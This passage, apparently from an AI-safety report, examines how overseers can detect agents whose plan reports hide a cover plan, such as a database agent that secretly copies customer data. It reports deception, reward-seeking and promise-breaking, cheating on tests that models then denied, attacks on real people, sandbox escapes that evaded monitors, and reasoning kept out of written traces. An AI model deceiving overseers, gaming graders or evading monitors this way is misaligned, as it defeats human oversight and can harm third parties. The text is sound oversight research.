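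Even if some of an agent's answers would reveal its hidden plan, the overseer may never see one of them. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analysed AIs whose behaviour depends on an internal condition that is rare in tests but common in real use. If the condition arises with probability ε on each question, it will arise mε times on average over m questions. For example, if it arises once in 10,000 questions and the overseer asks 1,000, the average is 0.1 and the chance of seeing the behaviour at all is about 10%. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't raise ε unless the overseer knows something about the real conditions that would trigger the behaviour.

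Experiments suggest that the likelihood ratio can come close to one but often doesn't reach it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares toy models that have a hidden behaviour with control models that don't. The researchers tried ten ways of getting the models to reveal the behaviour, such as writing the start of the model's reply, and sampled 100 replies from each model for each method. Replies from the two groups pointed to the hidden behaviour at indistinguishable rates.

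*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports a partial failure to detect concealment. The researchers prompted a small model to conceal answers it knew, then tried to detect this from how the model spread its probability over possible outputs. The detector's score was how often it would rank a concealed answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.99 when the model gave its false answers hesitantly and 0.68 when the model gave them confidently. The result comes from one small model, and an overseer who reads only the text of a plan report has less information than this detector had.

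### What training on the check would reward

Inconsistent reports are a nuisance whatever causes them, so a developer might be tempted to train agents to pass the check. This training would reward any report that shifts in the predicted way, whether or not it is true. An agent that kept to its cover plan would get the reward, while the reward would be lost to the honest agent from the earlier example, whose price fell because the new instruction told it about a better tool.

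Researchers have already used a similar reward in mathematics. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes several solutions to a problem, and training rewards the ones that reach the most common answer, so nobody has to know the right answer. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains that this reward reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often. If that answer is wrong, the correct one can disappear from the model's output early in training. The paper also proves that making the model explore more doesn't fix this if the exploration treats all answers alike, because the correct answer may survive but can't become more common than the wrong one.

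Suppose the database agent reports 12 days in six out of ten sessions and a more realistic 18 days in the other four. Rewarding it for agreement between sessions would train it to report 12 every time, which would make its reports consistent but less accurate.

Something like this has happened in practice. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that a model under this kind of training learned to put the same incorrect answer in the answer box every time. Its written reasoning stayed mostly orderly, so a reader might not have noticed much wrong.

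Consistency training can also reduce bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven methods to 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and two of them did so in 80% of runs. But they tended to make models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. Sycophancy fell in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method.

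Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that is easily disturbed and strengthens behaviour that is stable. A properly worked-out cover plan would be stable in this sense, though they didn't test one. Their follow-up experiments suggest that much of the improvement came from retraining models on their own output. The step of choosing or refining those outputs, which is closer to rewarding reports that pass a check, contributed to the rise in sycophancy.

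*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) is the closest test of training against a deception check. Cundy and Gleave trained models using a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth earned 1, and a detected lie earned −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie earns 2 − 3t points on average, which is more than the truth earns when t is below one third. A model can also learn which lies the detector misses and tell more of those.

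Some of their models did learn to evade the detector, and these gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. Others became honest. The outcome depended on three things:

- how many lies the detector caught
- how freely the model could try out new answers during training
- how strongly training penalised it for drifting away from an honest starting model.

When models learned from a fixed set of example answers instead of their own attempts, the deception rate stayed below 25% with realistic detectors. Training against a check therefore doesn't always lead a model to evade it. The consistency check is still a poor choice for such training, because a capable agent's cover plan should fail it no more often than an honest report would.

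### Evidence that training can teach models to please a grader

An agent might also learn a general tendency to give graders what they want, even without any training on plan reports. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. The run used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for output that scores well, and included no safety training.

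A model that tries to please its grader behaves identically to one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of each model and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. These taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other the reverse. The researchers used training rather than just putting these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or realise it was being tested.

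Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
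| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. In one transcript, it described breaking its promise as "explicit deception" in its private reasoning, then broke it anyway. This is direct evidence that a model can state one intention and act on another, at least in a short task.

A test about falsifying reports to a regulator gave a similar result. The researchers also used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

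A model with a hidden plan might give consistent reports of its plans, whether or not they are true, if it believes that overseers reward consistency.

The result comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and from versions that had not been through safety training. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. None of the tasks involved a plan report or a hidden long-term aim. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, and only the second kind has much reason to maintain a cover plan. The study supports the claim that reinforcement learning can make honesty depend on the grader, but it doesn't show that such training produces agents with cover plans.

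### Why nobody can easily measure the check's success

To measure how often the check catches cover plans, a tester needs agents known to have them. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack clear examples of *strategic deception*, where an AI tries to create a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They describe three ways an apparent example can mislead.

A false answer may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. A false answer may also be role-play. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to face the President after covering up a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also wrote stage directions such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing a story. Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When the researchers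 told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise, so it may not have been lying about its identity.

A tester could tell the database agent that it secretly wants the customer list and must hide this. If the agent fails the check, the tester learns how well it plays an assigned role. An agent that came to want the list through training might be either more or less careful.

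Training a model to hold a secret aim is difficult. According to Smith and colleagues, models trained to lie often admit it as soon as someone asks, so they are too easy to catch. Researchers can train them not to admit it, but then it is hard to confirm that the training instilled the secret belief.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) questioned models that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. It asked about goals the models had and goals they didn't have, then compared the denials. But it kept only the lies that a second program had flagged based on the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues had warned that such labels miss any deception a model leaves unstated, as a capable deceiver would be expected to do.

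Existing tests also focus more on made-up content than on omissions. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 deception benchmarks and found that all of them test for made-up content, but only 18% test for omissions. The database agent's cover plan is mostly an omission, since the agent will carry out the four steps it reports.

Catching an agent copying the list after it gave a clean report doesn't prove that it had a hidden plan when it wrote the report. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, demonstrates the problem with a guessing game. Shkolnikov showed two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

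A standard language model's state depends only on the text so far, and that text was identical in every run, so no run could have contained a secret choice of its own. The models chose an option only when they had to name one. But when Shkolnikov wrote a particular secret choice into the text, the models gave it about 99.9% of their probability when asked later, which shows that they can keep to a secret choice once it exists.

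Similarly, the database agent may decide to copy the list only on day 2, when it finds an open connection. If someone then asks whether it had planned this all along, it may answer "yes" and be making up that explanation on the spot. The agent could still have learned a general tendency to copy data in training, without having made any specific decision before it reported.

Testers can underestimate the share of cover plans the check catches if they assume that every agent that copies the list intended to when it reported its plan. Suppose 20 agents copy the list, but only 12 intended to when they reported. If the check flags 6 of those 12, it has caught half of the cover plans. A tester who assumes that all 20 agents had cover plans will put the figure at 30%.

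Shkolnikov did find some behaviour that depended on whether it could mislead someone. The two models played a trading agent that had used inside information, and they were more inclined to conceal this from a manager who didn't already know than from one who did. The difference was 33 percentage points for one model and 13 for the other, though it varied greatly with the wording of the question. Because the prompt supplied the role, the experiment can't show that either model had a deceptive aim of its own.

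### What the check can still catch

A check can be worth running even if capable deceivers pass it, because most bad reports probably don't come from them. In the earlier invented example, 50 of 1,000 reports were fabricated. Suppose that 10 of the other 950 are cover plans by agents that plan as well as honest ones. Fabricated reports still fail 60% of the time, and all the others, including the cover plans, fail 20% of the time.

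| | All reports | Fail | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 940 | 188 | 752 |
| Fabricated | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Cover plan | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The check still removes more than half of the fabrications, so a pass lowers the chance of fabrication. But a pass leaves the chance of a cover plan at about 1%, so it gives the overseer no evidence about hidden plans.

The check catches more deceivers if some of them are less capable. If five of the ten agents with cover plans had worked them out badly, and those five failed the check as often as fabricated reports do, it would flag about four of the ten instead of two. Smith and colleagues observed that models trained to lie often confess when asked, which suggests that weak deceivers exist, at least among models that researchers have made for testing.

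To pass the check, a deceptive AI also has to produce a workable plan for the job it was given and stand by specific steps, dates and prices under every change the overseer tries. The overseer can then compare this detailed account with what the AI later does.

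## What can be added to make a false plan harder to sustain?

The most useful addition is to have the agent carry out some of the changed tasks, because a run can reveal steps that its reports leave out. Solvers and other models can predict how an honest plan would change, but a capable agent with a false plan will usually match those predictions. Detectors that read a model's internal activity test for dishonesty more directly, though researchers have tried them mainly on small models and simple tasks. Training for consistency can make explanations more informative, but it can also reward lies that stay consistent.

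### Running a sample of the changed tasks

Suppose the firm asks its agent for database plans under 20 instruction changes, each in a fresh session. Once it has all 20 reports, the firm picks five at random and has the agent do those jobs in a *sandbox*, a closed-off copy of the firm's systems with made-up customer records. It then compares each of the five reports with the record of what the agent did. The agent can't know which five the firm will pick, so it can't save its honest reports for those.

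The chance of catching a hidden step depends on how often the agent would take it. If the agent would copy the customer list in one run out of five, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five runs includes a copy is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten runs, it is 89%. If the agent would copy the list in only one run out of 50, the chance with five runs is about 10%.

The closest published test is in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, where a language model answers questions about a game-playing model. It drafts an answer and breaks it into separate claims, for example, that the player made a stone pickaxe to get iron. To test that claim, it removes the iron from the game and runs the player again. If the player still makes the pickaxe, the claim is wrong, and the language model deletes or rewrites it.

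To score the final explanation, the researchers had an evaluator derive five predictions from it, then ran the player to see how many came true. Testing the claims gave an average score of 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the next best method. On questions about the player's future plans, it scored 0.48, and no other method scored above 0.17. When the language model only reflected on its draft and revised it, the average was 0.18. An overseer who tells an agent to "double-check your plan" may therefore gain very little.

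Each question took 38,700 tokens with the tests and 14,900 without them. Running the firm's agent would take far more. The researchers could restart a game from any position and look at a single move, whereas moving a database needs a long run for each instruction change. Their language model was also explaining a different program rather than its own plan.

Asking the agent what it did is easier than reading the log, but much less reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

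The sandbox also has to be secure. In July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity tests, models acted against real people who were not involved. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, but says test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

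*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated those tests in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because an agent that suspects it is being tested may leave the customer list alone until the real job.

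### Working out the answer with a solver

An overseer can trace a delay through four steps by hand, but probably not through 200. A constraint solver can do it if the overseer writes the job as a formal problem. In the database plan, let a, b, c and d be the days on which the four steps start, and w the length of any legal review of the guide:

- The build and the guide wait for the cleaning, so b ≥ a + 3 and c ≥ a + 3.
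- The switch-over waits for the build, so d ≥ b + 5.
- It also waits for the guide and its review, so d ≥ c + 2 + w.
- The job finishes on day d + 4.

The solver looks for the earliest finish. With no review it returns day 12, and with a 5-day review it returns day 14.

The weak point is the translation from ordinary language. Suppose a model mistranslates "lawyers must review the finished guide for 5 days" as a review that runs while the agent is still writing. The third condition becomes d ≥ c + 5, and the solver returns day 12. The solver's arithmetic is correct, but an honest agent that reports day 14 fails the check.

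Such mistakes may be common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and checking agents' plans. On one benchmark, only 24.8–34.2% of the models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. Translations with the wrong meaning usually still follow the formal language's grammar, so a solver will accept them.

If 70% of translations are wrong and half of those change the finishing date, a flawless, honest agent will fail 35% of the checks. The true rate for current models could be very different. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main findings their lowest rating for certainty, because each rests on one or two narrow studies.

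PDoctor, an early testing tool, avoids the problem by working in the opposite direction. As Ji, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents through Synthesized User Inputs*, it starts with formal constraints, such as "the status check comes before the restart", and uses the Z3 solver to make sure that some plan can satisfy them all. It then turns the constraints into a written request. The agent carries out the request with mock tools, and PDoctor checks the order of the agent's tool calls against the original constraints. An extended version adds constraints on time and duration.

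Ji and colleagues found thousands of faulty plans this way across three agent frameworks running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on them. An overseer can likewise write each instruction change as a formal constraint before putting it into words. The firm's original request still needs translating into formal constraints, but a person can check that translation once and reuse it for every change.

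The solver takes the length of each step from the baseline report, so it can find contradictions but not bad estimates. It also can't expose a workable cover plan, for the reasons given in the argument from cover plans. To deal with the copied customer list, the firm would need a rule such as "no customer data leaves the network" and software that blocks any action that breaks it.

Blocking individual actions may not be enough for agents to complete tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues describe one study in which software stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes and, in most settings, completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

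### Asking other models for the same plan

The firm could also give the task and its files to several other models and ask each for a plan, a price and a finishing date. If four of them expect about 12 days and the agent reports 30, the overseer can ask why the agent's estimate is so much longer. This requires only a few extra model calls, although the firm may have to show its files to several companies.

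Averaging the answers removes errors only to the extent that the models make different ones. Suppose each model's estimate is typically off by s days and the correlation between any two models' errors is r. The average of k estimates is then typically off by

s × √(r + (1 − r)/k).

Here are the results for s = 4 days, with an invented correlation of 0.6 in the last column:

| Number of models | Typical error if errors are independent | Typical error if r = 0.6 |
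|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 days | 4.0 days |
| 5 | 1.8 days | 3.3 days |
| 20 | 0.9 days | 3.1 days |

When models share errors, going from 5 models to 20 hardly helps. Nobody appears to have measured how correlated models' errors are in plan reports, but there are signs that the correlation is high. All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested tended to underestimate their token use, so averaging their estimates would also have given an underestimate. Using several copies of one model would probably make the problem worse.

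Shared errors can even make a fabricated report look better than an honest one. An agent that makes up its figures will tend to choose typical ones, and so will the other models. An agent that opens the customer records and finds thousands of duplicates may correctly allow more time for cleaning than the other models do. The overseer should give every model the same access to the records and treat disagreement as a reason to check the facts.

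Shared expectations can also hide what is unusual about a particular system. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* reports a separate test in which a language model explained a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The model relied on general knowledge and did not run the program. Its explanations were correct 78% of the time about how changes to a case would move the program's estimate, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers retrained the program without the number of previous crimes, its most important piece of information, the score fell to 54%.

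Other models can predict a model's behaviour about as well as it can predict its own, but the overseer is mainly worried about an agent that behaves unlike the others. Comparing the needs listed in each model's plan may therefore be more useful than comparing the dates, because a request that only the firm's agent makes will stand out.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model produces numbers at each of its layers as it processes text. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small program that reads these numbers and estimates whether the model is about to make a false statement. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) used a probe to detect agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. Their probe combines the numbers from the first step, the last few steps before the final report, and the report itself.

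Xu and colleagues collected 3,210 runs from three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Some tasks were possible, but others required a file that the agent couldn't open or download, so an honest agent had to admit failure. In 940 runs, the agent claimed or implied success anyway. The probe caught 83–88% of these false claims, depending on the model, and 73–78% of the reports it flagged were false. The probe did better than two outside models that read the full log, even though it never compared the report with the log directly.

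About 29% of the reports in this collection were false. If only 1% of a firm's reports were false and the probe performed the same, roughly one flag in 15 would be correct.

Xu and colleagues also used the probe during runs. When the probe indicated a high risk of a false claim, the agent had to review its earlier actions before continuing. The table shows how often agents falsely claimed to have completed impossible tasks.

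| Instructions to the agent | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't give up" | 80.9% | 57.9% |
| Report any limitations honestly | 33.1% | 37.7% |
| "Don't give up", with the probe | 19.7% | 18.4% |
| Report any limitations honestly, with the probe | 9.8% | 14.0% |

A simple request for honesty prevented many of the false claims without any access to the model's internals, so overseers should try it first.

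The probe sometimes failed badly. One agent had to find an ingredient in a presentation that contained only random filler. It answered "Philosopher's Stone", and the probe estimated the risk of a false claim at 0.04%. When Xu and colleagues left web research out of the training examples, the probe for Qwen3-8B did no better than chance on those tasks, although a few labelled examples largely fixed this. Each model needs its own probe, and a firm that rents a closed model usually can't see its internal activity.

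Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to detect lying without training on labelled lies. The method splits a model's internal activity into separate patterns and measures how much of it lies outside the eight strongest. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns, the score is

1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

In theory, a model that has learned the truth but says something else has more competing activity. To separate lying from simply being wrong, Nyoma trained one small model to learn the right answers but give wrong ones after a trigger word, and another to give the same wrong answers without first learning the right ones. The first model's score for competing activity was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high as the second's.

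Nyoma then asked three ordinary models factual questions, once plainly and once in a role-play that called for a false answer. In all 92 pairs, the lie scored higher. The method also identified every lie in a game where two of the models invented their own false answers, even when they were told to hide the deception.

Most of these tests compared a lie with an honest answer to the same question, but an overseer usually has no honest plan report to compare with. In the smallest model, honest mistakes also raised the score, so an agent struggling with a difficult schedule might look dishonest. The largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters. A related probe, trained on one model family and used on another, worked well until Nyoma lengthened the honest prompts to match the lying ones. Its score on one transfer then fell from 0.96 to near 0, where 0.5 is chance.

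Both studies looked for untrue statements, but neither tested a cover plan, which deceives mostly by omission. Neither tested a model trained to evade the detector either, and Cundy and Gleave found that some models learn to do this.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the developer makes that reasoning available, an overseer needs no special equipment to search it for plans that don't appear in the report. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

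Models can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems of about six minutes. A four-step schedule is probably easier than those problems, so a model could work out both the reported plan and the hidden one without either appearing in its written reasoning.

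Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when instructed to, but they still struggle to keep it out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. Longer jobs may therefore give the overseer a better chance of finding a hidden aim. AISI explicitly told the models it tested to leave content out, so its results don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

In another AISI test, relevant to anyone who relies on execution records, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes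 that needed the most complicated actions.

A log can contain evidence that the monitor misses. The firm should block outside connections as well as watch for them, and have the monitor read the AI's reasoning alongside its actions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

### Training for consistency

A developer can also train a model so that its explanations better predict its behaviour. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a model answers a question twice, once with a hint such as the user's opinion and once without it. A second model reads the reasoning given with the hint and predicts the answer given without it. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state that the hint influenced it. Training then favours reasoning that led to correct predictions.

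This worked well for hints. A combined score for spotting hints that mattered and dismissing those that didn't rose by about 35 points. On one set of questions, the second model caught 87% of the answers that a hint had changed, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Training raised the score by at least 25 points more than the best prompt did, but it lowered accuracy on the questions themselves by one or two points.

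In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and adds that they think it was fine. Before training, the model agreed and called the act minor. After training, it said the act was inconsiderate but that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view. It still agreed with the user, but a reader could now see why.

The gains were much smaller for more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance. Prediction accuracy rose by only about two points, and part of this came from more consistent answers rather than better explanations. For hints *against* an answer, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. The researchers saw no transfer between training on hints and training on general changes. They did not test plan reports. A new deadline is closer to a general change than to a hint, so this method might do little for such reports.

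Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should make consistency a general goal of training. They propose scoring groups of related answers together, with 0 for a consistent group and −1 for an inconsistent one. The model would then learn to maximise

L + λ × (average consistency score),

where L is its score on ordinary training and λ sets how much consistency counts. Ordinary training has to stay in the formula, because a model could otherwise become consistent by giving cautious, useless answers. An agent might learn to report every plan as "about two weeks, subject to review".

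Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty. They also worry that this kind of training could give a model a more stable picture of itself and its situation, which might help it anticipate oversight. But they argue that deception becomes harder to sustain as the tests cover more situations, and that a model trained to describe itself accurately might report its deceptive aims.

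How convincing this is depends on what the training compares. If it compares plan reports only with one another, a capable agent can satisfy it with a cover plan. If it compares reports with execution records, an agent that copies the customer list without reporting it will lose reward whenever the training process detects the copy. Pres and colleagues' framework allows both comparisons.

Even then, the developer has to choose whether to correct the agent's reports or its behavior. Training the agent to report the copying makes its reports more honest, while training it to follow its reported plan should stop the copying. But if the reported plan is bad, the second option would teach the agent to carry it out anyway. In either case, the developer should keep some kinds of instruction change out of training and use them only as tests, since a model can learn to pass one kind without improving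 on another.
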